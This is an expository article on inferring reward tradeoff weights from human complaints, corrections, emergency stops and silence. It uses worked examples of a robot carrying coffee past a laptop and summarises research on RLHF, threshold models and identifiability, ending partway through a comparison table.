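# Learning tradeoff weights from complaints, corrections and interventions

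## What tradeoff weights are and what a complaint says about them

Tradeoff weights are numbers that set how much each goal counts when a system cannot fully meet all of its goals. For example, a robot that hurries passes closer to fragile objects, and a chatbot that refuses more dangerous requests also refuses more harmless ones. Someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, and the weights encode that decision for the computer. Engineers can set the weights by hand or infer them from what people do, including their complaints. A complaint is a signal that people give only when the system's behaviour seems bad to them, by objecting, correcting the system, stopping it or taking over.

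Tradeoff weights are hard to set by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and from the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could write down weights that would produce good driving. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

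### Features, weights and scores

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that someone may care about, such as time taken or closeness to an object. Abbeel and Ng multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the reward, a score for how good the behaviour is, and the system looks for the behaviour with the highest score. For a whole path, one first totals each feature along the path:

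score(path) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

A weighted sum is a simplification, since it makes the tenth second of a nuisance exactly as bad as the first. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still defends it, partly with two arguments that go back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. A weighted sum keeps the computation feasible, and a designer who wants a nonlinear effect can build it into a feature, for example by using squared time instead of time. People can also read the resulting weights.

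Only the ratios of the weights affect which behaviour scores highest. Doubling every weight doubles every path's score without changing their ranking, so a robot that weighs time at 1 and safety at 2 behaves just like one that weighs them at 50 and 100. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Abbeel and Ng cap the total size of the weights at 1. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) hold one weight fixed and learn the others relative to it, so with two features they have only one weight to learn.

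In one of their simulations, a robot carried a cup of coffee for a person who did not want the cup to pass over a laptop. The two features were the path's length and its closeness to the laptop. Here is a version with three possible paths and invented numbers.

| Path | Total seconds | Seconds over the laptop | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −10 − 4w | w is below 1 |
| B | 13 | 1 | −13 − w | w is between 1 and 3 |
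| C | 16 | 0 | −16 | w is above 3 |

The score is minus the seconds taken, minus w times the seconds over the laptop. So w is the most seconds of delay a person would accept to spare the laptop one second under the cup. Switching from A to B adds 3 seconds and removes 3 seconds of exposure, which improves the score if w exceeds 1. Switching from B to C adds another 3 seconds but removes only one second of exposure, so w has to exceed 3. A and B tie when w is exactly 1, and B and C tie when it is exactly 3.

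The robot does not need the exact value of w to behave well here, because someone with w = 1.2 and someone with w = 2.8 both want path B. On another desk with other paths, those two people might want different paths, so an estimate of w that is good enough for one task can fail in the next.

### What different kinds of feedback imply

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the person's own reward. Kinds of feedback differ mostly in which options the person passed over. If the person chooses without error, the chosen option scores at least as high as each of those options, and each of these inequalities rules out some weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible region, which is an interval when the weight is a single number w.

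In a demonstration, a person gives a full example of the wanted behaviour. If someone guides the arm along path B, then B is better than both A and C, so w lies between 1 and 3.

In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours and judges which is better. Picking C over A implies that −16 is greater than −10 − 4w, so w is greater than 1.5.

Now suppose the robot sets off along A and the person pushes it onto B. This is a correction, a complaint that also shows a better version. It implies only that the person prefers B to A, and so that w exceeds 1. Values of 2 and 20 both fit, although a person with w = 20 would have been even happier with C.

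Jeon and colleagues also describe a bolder reading, in which a correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. On that reading, the correction implies that the person prefers B to C as well, which narrows w to between 1 and 3, just as the demonstration did. But the person may never have thought of C, or may not have been able to push the arm that far. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes this implicit set of options and that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

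Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the cautious reading of corrections and compare how fast each kind of feedback shrinks the feasible region. With five items of each kind in one simulated task, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one beats many alternatives at once. Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops each add one inequality, and they left increasingly large regions, in that order. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

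The cup example shows how that reversal can happen. A person with w = 2 demonstrates B every time, and a thousand demonstrations still leave w anywhere between 1 and 3. If the same person is asked to choose between A and C, neither of which they want, they pick C, which raises the lower limit to 1.5. A question can therefore be informative even if it is about behaviour that nobody would choose. Complaints lack this advantage, because people complain only about what the robot does.

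### Comparisons and RLHF

Most current work on learning from human judgement uses comparisons and is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to earn a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from preferences to two papers of 2011. The modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one. A neural network learned to predict a reward that explained their choices, while the robot trained to earn that reward. Each comparison took three to five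 seconds on average, and the experiments with human raters required between half an hour and five hours of human time.

People make mistakes, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices without assuming perfection. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(score of X) / (exp(score of X) + exp(score of Y))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. With w = 2, the cup's paths A, B and C score −18, −15 and −16, so the model predicts that the person prefers B to A about 95% of the time and B to C about 73%. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance of a random answer, because raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

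Many versions multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) does. A high coefficient makes choices nearly certain, and a coefficient of zero makes every option equally likely. Choices alone cannot separate the coefficient from the overall size of the weights, because the formula contains only their product. A careful person with mild preferences therefore looks the same as a careless person with strong ones. We can still estimate the ratios between the weights, which are what matter for behaviour.

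Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences in features between the two options. The data therefore can't determine the weight of a feature on which the options never differ.

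In language models, the features have no names. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model that takes its features from the network's internal representation of a prompt and its answer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B. A tradeoff such as helpfulness against caution is spread over those numbers and has no single w. The training recipe is otherwise similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model, then optimise the language model against that reward. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

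Comparisons are so common that many people use "RLHF" to mean only learning from comparisons, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited way for people to express what they want.

### Four kinds of complaint

A comparison answers a question that a designer chose to ask. Complaints arrive unasked, and they vary in how much they show.

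The least informative feedback is a bare complaint, such as a thumbs-down, an angry message or a shake of the head, which rejects a path without offering an alternative. If someone objects to path A, some other path must be better, so w exceeds 1. If they object to path B, either A is better and w is below 1, or C is better and w is above 3. The complaint doesn't show whether the robot was too slow or too close to the laptop.

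Jeon and colleagues interpret an emergency stop, which halts the system, as a preference for standing still over carrying on. Suppose the person stops the arm on path A just before it reaches the laptop. The score above left out the value of delivering the coffee because all three paths deliver it, but a halted arm does not, so interpreting the stop requires that value. Say the delivery is worth v seconds. Jeon and colleagues let the halted path run for as long as the original would have, so the 10 seconds cancel, and the stop implies that 4w exceeds v. If the coffee is worth 20 seconds of waiting, w exceeds 5. That is a strong conclusion, but it depends entirely on v. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, since they are rare and carry little information.

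A person makes a correction by showing a better version of the behaviour, and an intervention, also called a takeover, by taking control while the system acts. Kaufmann and colleagues separate the two by timing. A correction made at the end leaves a record of both the original and the improved behaviour, but a takeover stops the original path before it finishes, so one has to estimate where it was heading. An intervention also provides two kinds of evidence, that the person stepped in at all and what they did next. The boundary is blurry in practice. Roboticists usually call a push on a moving arm a correction because it indicates where the arm should have gone, even though the push happens during the action.

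New kinds of correction keep appearing. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct the robot by moving objects in the scene instead of moving the robot.

### Why learn from complaints at all

The main attraction of this feedback is that it takes little extra effort to collect. People already object to, push and switch off machines for their own reasons, and in doing so they "leak" information about what they want, as Jeon and colleagues put it. For a long time robot controllers discarded that information. The conventional design, as Losey and colleagues describe it, treats a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its original plan once the person lets go, so the person with the laptop has to push it again on the next trip. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the weights are wrong.

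Complaining also takes less expertise than demonstrating. A person needs much less skill to complain about a bad delivery than to carry out a good one. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task well, and for some tasks there is no such person. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Complaints also concern the system's real behaviour in its real surroundings, which clips prepared in advance may not cover.

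There are two worries about this. One is that complaints leave a lot undetermined. Suppose that after the push from A to B, the robot takes path B and nobody touches it again. w could still be above 3, and C better than B. If w is 3.5, B scores −16.5 and C scores −16, and few people would get up to correct a loss equivalent to half a second. Losey and colleagues build such tolerance into their simulated person, who corrects the arm only when it strays beyond a set distance from the preferred path. When nobody corrects the robot, the person may be satisfied, may find the loss too small to bother about, or may not be in the room.

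The other worry is that some of the people affected may not complain. Suppose the laptop's owner sits next to the arm and pushes it away on every trip, until the robot settles on path C. Five colleagues now wait 6 seconds longer for each coffee than they would if the robot took path A. None of them thinks this is worth a complaint, and perhaps none knows that a faster path exists. Weights fitted to the complaints will then closely match the owner's preferences and leave out those of the other five. A designer who asks people to compare paths can at least choose whom to ask.

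## Modelling when people complain and when they stay silent

A system that learns from complaints infers a person's probable weights from their reactions. It needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible reaction under each possible set of weights. Bayes' rule then shifts belief towards the weights that made the actual reaction more probable. If a complaint is three times as probable under w = 2 as under w = 1, observing one triples the odds of w = 2 over w = 1. Silence is also a reaction, and usually the most common one, so the likelihood has to cover it.

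### Complaints as choices

Jeon and colleagues, who treat all feedback as a choice in line with the person's own reward, build each likelihood from two parts. One part is the set of options the person chose from, most of which usually remain unspoken. The other is a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour that follows from it. The mapping is necessary because the weights give scores to paths, and a push or a press of a button is not a path. The probability of each option then has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, extended to any number of options:

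P(option) = exp(β × score of its path) / sum of exp(β × score of path) over all options

Here β is the rationality coefficient. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Among all probability distributions in which a person's choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

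For an emergency stop, pressing the button maps to the halted path, and doing nothing maps to the path the robot had planned:

P(stop) = exp(β × score of halted path) / (exp(β × score of halted path) + exp(β × score of planned path))

When someone stops the arm on path A just before the laptop, the halted path scores 4w − v higher than the planned one, where v is again the value of delivering the coffee. The probability of a stop is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4w − v))). If v is 20 and β is 1, a person with w = 6 stops the arm about 98% of the time, and a person with w = 4 about 2% of the time.

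For a correction, the formula uses the bolder reading, with every possible push as an option. A push moves the arm at a single moment, so the grounding function has to extend it to a whole path. Jeon and colleagues bend the original path smoothly so that it passes through the new position and keeps its start and end:

P(push) = exp(β × score of the path bent by this push) / sum of exp(β × score of bent path) over all possible pushes

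The estimate of w depends heavily on which pushes the designer includes in the model. Suppose the person can leave the arm on path A or push it onto B or C. With β at 1, someone with w = 2 pushes it onto B about 71% of the time. Someone with w = 20 would do so less than once in ten million trips, because C is so much better for them. If the model includes B as the only correction, someone with w = 20 pushes the arm onto B almost every time. A push onto B therefore almost rules out w = 20 if the model includes C, but is consistent with w = 20 if the model leaves C out.

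A complaint alone doesn't specify an alternative path. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the path the person had expected over the one the robot took, because experiments have shown that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations. The robot never sees the expected path, so the designer has to supply a guess.

People often have more than one way to complain, and which one they choose is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal on a small grid without crossing lava, and a person who could either correct it or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, switching the robot off was the better choice, so a robot that took the unused corrections into account could be more confident that lava was bad. This only works if people choose sensibly between the types of feedback, and someone may switch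 the robot off simply because the switch is closer. When the simulated person chose at random, a robot that assumed a sensible choice made badly distorted estimates. Jeon and colleagues consider it safer to drop the assumption for such people.

### A threshold for complaining

The two-option formulas have an odd consequence. At w = 1, paths A and B are equally good, and the formula predicts that the person will push the arm from A to B half the time. Real people would mostly leave it alone, because complaining takes effort. Jeon and colleagues mention that one could add this effort to their model. The threshold model makes it explicit:

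P(complaint) = Φ((gap − c) / σ)

The gap is the value lost compared with the alternative the person has in mind. The complaint threshold c is how much trouble it is to complain, in the same units as the gap. Φ is the normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and σ measures the noise in people's reactions. When the gap equals c, the person complains half the time. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a model of this kind to train robots from takeovers. Its gap is between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do.

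Suppose someone watches the arm take path A and has path B in mind. The gap is 3w − 3 seconds. If c is 1.5 seconds and there is very little noise, the person complains only if w exceeds 1.5. If σ is 1 second, the probability of a complaint rises more gradually as w increases. The table starts with five values of w at 20% each and shows the probability of each after one trip.

| w | Gap in seconds | Chance of a complaint | Probability of w after silence | Probability of w after a complaint |
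|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.1% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 7% | 37% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 93% | 3% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 40% |

Silence is therefore evidence that w is low, and a complaint is evidence that it is high.

The formula doesn't specify how long a stretch of behaviour the gap should cover. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress for a while. An obvious measure, the gap between the robot's current action and the best one available at that moment, was about the same whether or not people took over.

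Teegavarapu and colleagues then tried to predict takeovers in held-out data. A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of them, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. Only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the progress rule were real interventions, against 11.4% for the current-action rule and 8.4% for random guessing. A threshold model shouldn't be expected to predict exactly when someone will complain, but the comparison favours a gap that adds up losses over time, as the gap in the cup example does by covering the whole path.

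### Ignoring silence, counting it as approval, or modelling it

In the earlier example, a person pushes the arm from A to B and then says nothing when it takes B on the next trip. We now assume that c is 1.5, there is almost no noise, and the person compares each path with the best alternative.

A designer who ignores the silence learns only from the push, which puts w above 1. However many quiet trips follow, they give this designer no upper limit on w. If only people who want more distance from the laptop complain, every new piece of evidence raises the estimate of w.

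A designer who counts the silence as approval concludes that B is the best path and that w lies between 1 and 3. This is wrong for someone with w = 4, who prefers C by one second but does not think the difference is worth an interruption.

A designer who models the silence reasons that the loss on path A must be more than 1.5 seconds, so w exceeds 1.5. The loss on path B must be less than 1.5 seconds, so w is below 4.5. This range includes the person with w = 4, but it depends on having the right value of c. If c is really 3, someone with w = 5 would react in the same way, and the model would wrongly exclude them.

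Counting silence as approval works better when the behaviour is already good. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in videos of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time. A program then learned to play with the help of their judgements, and it learned better when the researchers counted silence as "good", even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as "bad".

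But the videos showed the experimenters' own play, which was better than random. Even without any human judgement, labelling every move "good" helped more than labelling every move "bad". Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains their result. They also found that a designer can't simply announce what silence will mean. On one of the two game boards, the program averaged 413 points with feedback from volunteers who had no instructions about silence, and 371 with feedback from volunteers who were told that silence would count as "good". With no teacher, it averaged 354.

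### Trainers whose silence means different things

Silence can also mean disapproval. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, measured how common such habits are and built a program that learns what each trainer's silence means.

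Their model describes a trainer with three numbers. After an action that the trainer takes to be correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊. After one that seems wrong, the probability is μ₋. The trainer also misjudges an action with probability ε. This gives:

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. Silence is therefore evidence of a mistake, because it is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two μ values are swapped, and silence is about six times as likely after a correct action. If the two values are equal, silence carries no information about whether the action was correct.

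Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers from a university and from online dog-training groups. Participants taught an animated dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the participant could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, participants usually rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes. In 93 sessions, they usually responded to both. In 6 sessions, they mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct moves, and in the remaining 3 they rarely responded at all.

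The dog trainers probably account for some of the preference for rewards. Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. In 446 of the 519 sessions where the trainee learned at least half the task, people responded to both correct and wrong moves, and in only 4 did they mostly punish. So people who are free to praise seldom limit themselves to complaints. A system that accepts only complaints forces them to, but its designer at least knows that silence is not withheld praise.

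In the first volunteer study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. Loftin and colleagues compared their probability model, set to ignore silence, with two simpler programs that scored each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1 and averaged the results. The probability model learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the averaging program that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted silence as zero. Counting silence as zero causes a problem when a trainer stops praising a move that the dog has mastered, because the move's average then falls back towards zero. This study supports treating feedback as evidence about which action is right, but it does not test whether modelling silence helps.

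The second study tested this with 26 people who finished training at least one dog. One version of the program again ignored silence, and the other estimated each trainer's μ values during training. It did so by using situations where explicit feedback had already revealed the right move, and measuring how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves. The version that estimated μ learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the other. The two did not differ significantly in how quickly they learned the first half or three quarters of the task, as one would expect if a program has to learn some right answers before it can interpret silence.

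Loftin and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when a program gets the habit wrong. They measured the average number of steps the program took to identify the right behaviour from 192 possible targets on a grid.

| Simulated trainer | Program knows the habit | Program infers the habit | Program ignores silence | Program assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 65 | 69 | 153 | Fails in most runs |
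| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Fails in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time, but misinterpreting it usually prevented learning altogether, so a designer who has no idea what silence means is better off ignoring it. Interpreting silence correctly could help a lot, particularly when people give feedback by complaining. With the trainer who mostly punished, the program with correct information about this habit needed only about 11 explicit responses, compared with 37 for the program that ignored silence, because each silent step helped confirm what it had already learned.

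### Choices to settle before fitting the weights

Before fitting any weights, a designer has to decide which alternative the person has in mind. With c at 1.5 and little noise, silence on path A implies that w is below 1.5 if the person is thinking of B, but only that it is below about 1.9 if they are thinking of C. For bare complaints, the assumed alternative can reverse the conclusion. With the same threshold, an objection to path B implies that w is below 0.5 if the person was thinking of A, and above 4.5 if they were thinking of C. A designer who is unsure can average the likelihood over several alternatives, which gives weaker but safer conclusions. A correction is easier to interpret because it shows at least one path the person had in mind.

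The designer also has to consider whether the person saw the behaviour at all. As Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues point out in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (2019), earlier methods of learning from feedback treated an absent teacher just like one who watched and chose to say nothing. A simple remedy is to multiply the probability of a complaint by a, the probability that the person was watching:

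P(complaint) = a × Φ((gap − c) / σ)

The probability a that the person was watching greatly affects what we can infer from silence. With σ at 1, silence on path A is about 740 times as probable for someone with w = 0.5 as for someone with w = 2.5 if both were certainly watching, but only twice as probable if there was an even chance that they were. The strength of the evidence from a complaint doesn't depend on a, because a is a factor in the probability of a complaint for every w and cancels out.

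A robot can also ask people to watch. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues built a system that records which actions the teacher has seen. It asks for attention when it has no record of an approved action for its current situation, but never twice in quick succession. They tested it with 12 people who copied lists of words by hand while a robot sorted cups. Participants copied 77.5% more than with an earlier version that let them decide when to look up. The robot received 48.5% less feedback and performed no worse. Such requests also make silence easier to interpret, because the person was probably watching.

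Finally, c can be the same for everyone or differ from person to person. Suppose two people have w = 2, so that path A is 3 seconds worse than B for both. If one has a threshold of 1.5 and the other a threshold of 4, only the first will complain. A model that uses a threshold of 1.5 for both will estimate the quiet person's w at below 1.5, as if they cared less about the laptop, when they are only more reluctant to complain. Personal thresholds avoid this error but require many observations of each person, and even then a high w can produce the same complaints as a low c. A common statistical compromise is to let each person have their own c but assume that these values cluster around a group average. The estimate for someone who has watched only a few trips then stays close to the average, and it moves away as evidence about that person builds up. Thresholds can also change over time. In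 the first dog study, about 15% of sessions ended with a different pattern of feedback from the one they began with.

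## Checking which weights the complaints can determine

Some weights stay uncertain no matter how many complaints a system collects. A weight is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. A designer can check this before collecting any data by working out what unlimited complaints would reveal. If a weight is not identifiable, the designer needs to show people different behaviour, collect another kind of feedback, or make an extra assumption.

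### Each complaint cuts the space of weights

We begin with people who make no mistakes and complain about any loss, however small. Suppose a notebook also lies on the desk. A second over the laptop is as bad as w₁ seconds of delay, and a second over the notebook is as bad as w₂. The robot sets off along a path that takes 10 seconds, including 4 over the laptop. The person pushes it onto a path that takes 12 seconds, with 1 second over the laptop and 2 over the notebook. The new path must score higher, so:

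−12 − w₁ − 2w₂ > −10 − 4w₁, which simplifies to 3w₁ − 2w₂ > 2

On a chart with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 2 is a straight line, and the correction rules out every point on one side of it. With three unknown weights the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. Every complaint that implies an alternative rules out one side of a boundary like this, and the weights that remain after all the complaints form the feasible region. A bare complaint can leave two separate regions. In the original example, an objection to path B leaves w below 1 and w above 3.

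A correction can cut the feasible region without showing a complete path. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses only the direction of a push, so "go left" is enough, and assumes that the push points towards some improvement. The cut always passes through the robot's current guess at the weights, because the robot has chosen the best path under that guess and a tiny change to the path therefore makes no difference to the score the guess gives it. The push shows which side of the cut the true weights are on. If the robot keeps its guess near the middle of the feasible region, each push rules out a large part of the region, whichever side the true weights are on.

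The designer has to choose a starting region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If the true weights lie outside the box, the cuts may eventually remove the whole region. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), which applies the same idea to a robot's safety limits, includes a way to detect this failure. An empty region can also mean that the person made a mistake or cares about a feature that the designer left out.

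### What each kind of feedback can compare

Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave the smallest feasible region when data are unlimited. Each demonstration, correction or stop implies that one path beats another. Comparisons can pair any two paths, so comparing those two can give the same inequality. The region left by all possible comparisons must therefore fit inside the region left by any of the other three types of feedback.

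Comparisons do better than the others only if they can also rank paths that the others leave unranked:

- Demonstrations show the best path but do not rank the inferior ones, such as A and C for someone with w = 2.
- Corrections link only paths with the same starting point, because the person changes a path that is already under way.
- Stops compare the rest of a path with standing still, so they involve only features found along that one path. Stopping the arm on path A provides no evidence about a notebook that lies beside path C.

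Larian and colleagues assume without proof that each of these gaps leaves at least one ranking open. In the cup example, all the paths start from the same place, so corrections could in theory do as well as comparisons. For instance, a push from A onto C would show that w exceeds 1.5. But a person with w = 2 has no reason to push the arm onto C when B is available. The theoretical region for corrections counts every possible improvement, including those nobody would bother to make, so it probably overstates how informative corrections are.

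Comparisons can also need a lot of data before their advantage appears. Larian and colleagues varied the number of items from 1 to 20 in a small grid with two features, averaging over 100 random draws at each step. One demonstration left only a thin wedge of possible weights. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first and nearly matched demonstrations at 15 to 20 items. Corrections and stops left wide wedges even after 20 items, because new ones tended to repeat earlier cuts. A designer who relies on complaints should therefore worry more about their variety than their number.

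### One setting may not be enough

Suppose the notebook lies on top of the laptop. Every second the robot spends over one is then also a second over the other, so people's reactions depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Weights of 4 and 1 fit those reactions as well as weights of 1 and 4. This ambiguity matters only when someone moves the notebook to the other side of the desk and the robot has to choose which of the two to pass over.

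Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for two environments where the person gives each feature the same weight in both. If the second environment allows a difference between paths that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, then some wrong weights fit all the feedback that anyone could give in the first environment but fail in the second. The proof uses a direction in which the weights can change without affecting any ranking in the first environment. In the notebook example, this means raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount. Moving the weights far enough in that direction must flip some ranking in the second environment.

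To see how common the problem is, they sampled 200 small grids with two kinds of cell and worked out which weights would be consistent with a full set of optimal demonstrations in each. The features and the kind of feedback were the same throughout, but some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights and others left a large region.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but they let the reward be any function of the situation, the action and its result, instead of a weighted sum of a few features. Under that assumption, many kinds of data from one environment, including demonstrations, leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the same actions have different results in a new environment. They also find that most kinds of feedback from the same environment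 leave similar gaps, so adding a new environment may narrow down the reward more than adding a new kind of feedback.

Larian and colleagues tested the value of varied settings with a program that first chooses a few informative layouts and then chooses feedback within them. Each of their two tasks had 50 layouts, including 10 that they kept from the program and used to measure regret, the value lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. In a 6 × 6 grid, the program reached zero regret with each of the four kinds of feedback, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback always left some regret.

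In the other task, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. Choosing the layouts carefully again brought regret close to zero. Learning from stops required the most layouts, an average of 12, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

With randomly chosen feedback, stops did better than comparisons in the lava task, although they ranked last in the theoretical analysis. The stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, so they gave direct information about the weight on lava, which was the largest. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so many comparisons between them were useless. Complaints also tend to come when something important is at stake, so this result is encouraging for learning from them. But the feedback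 came from a simulated teacher that knew the true weights and made no mistakes, and the result depends on one weight being much larger than the rest.

### When the remaining uncertainty matters

A designer can often tolerate some ambiguity, such as knowing only that w lies between 1 and 3. Skalse and colleagues propose a test for any source of data, under which the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

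Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless because it doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment. For example, we could add a bonus for entering part of the room and an equal penalty for leaving it. With suitable adjustments for timing, the two cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a complete record of expert behaviour can determine the reward only up to a term of this kind, a result that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. A weighted sum of a few named features avoids this ambiguity unless the features can be combined into such a term.

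Ambiguity about the weights does more harm when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a short path avoids a delay but carries a 5% risk of a spill. Knowing that a spill is worse than a delay doesn't tell the robot whether to take the risk, because that depends on how much worse it is. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, so they can be insufficient when outcomes are uncertain.

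Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace this yes-or-no test with a number. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible region and treat it as the true one. They instead propose choosing the behaviour whose worst loss across the region is smallest. That worst loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

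Suppose one correction has shown that w exceeds 1, and the designer is sure that it is at most 10. Path A could be worse than the best path by up to 34 seconds and path B by up to 7, both when w is 10. Path C could be worse by up to 2 seconds, when w is close to 1. The cautious choice is therefore C, and its worst-case loss of 2 seconds measures how uninformative the feedback is. If another complaint showed that w is below 3, the robot could take path B with no possible loss, and this measure would fall to zero even though w could still be anywhere between 1 and 3.

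### Telling strong preferences from a low threshold

Real people overlook small losses and react inconsistently. In the previous section's threshold model, the designer may not know the complaint threshold c or the amount of noise σ.

Noise in someone's choices can help determine w. If someone with w = 2 makes no mistakes, they always choose B over C, which shows only that w is below 3. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient of 1, they choose B about 73% of the time. That rate implies a difference of 1 second between the two scores, so w must be 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how large the differences are. They stress that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Complaint rates can also show how large the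 differences are, subject to the same caution about the noise.

Complaint rates also raise a new problem, because the rate on one path cannot separate the weight w from the threshold c. Suppose Ana and Ben both see path A and have path B in mind. Ana has w = 2 and c = 1.5, and for her path A is 3 seconds worse than B. Ben has w = 2.5 and c = 3, and for him it is 4.5 seconds worse. Both gaps exceed the person's threshold by 1.5 seconds, so if σ is 1 for both, each complains on 93% of trips. Even a million trips along path A would not reveal that Ben cares more about the laptop. Every combination with c = 3w − 4.5 gives the same rate, including w = 1.5 and c = 0, which describes someone who cares less than Ana but complains at the slightest loss.

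On this desk, the confusion is harmless because Ana and Ben both prefer path B. On another desk, the robot might need a 9-second detour to avoid spending 4 seconds over the laptop. Ben would want the detour because he would accept up to 10 extra seconds to avoid this, but Ana would not because she would accept only 8.

Observing their reactions to the overcautious path C solves this problem. When people compare path C with B, the gap is 3 − w. People who care more about the laptop complain more about A and less about C, while people with a higher threshold complain less about both. The table adds Cleo, who reacts less consistently, and path D, which takes 18 seconds and also avoids the laptop.

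| Person | w | c | σ | Complaints about A | Complaints about C | Complaints about D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 93% | 31% | 93% |
| Ben | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 0.6% | 31% |
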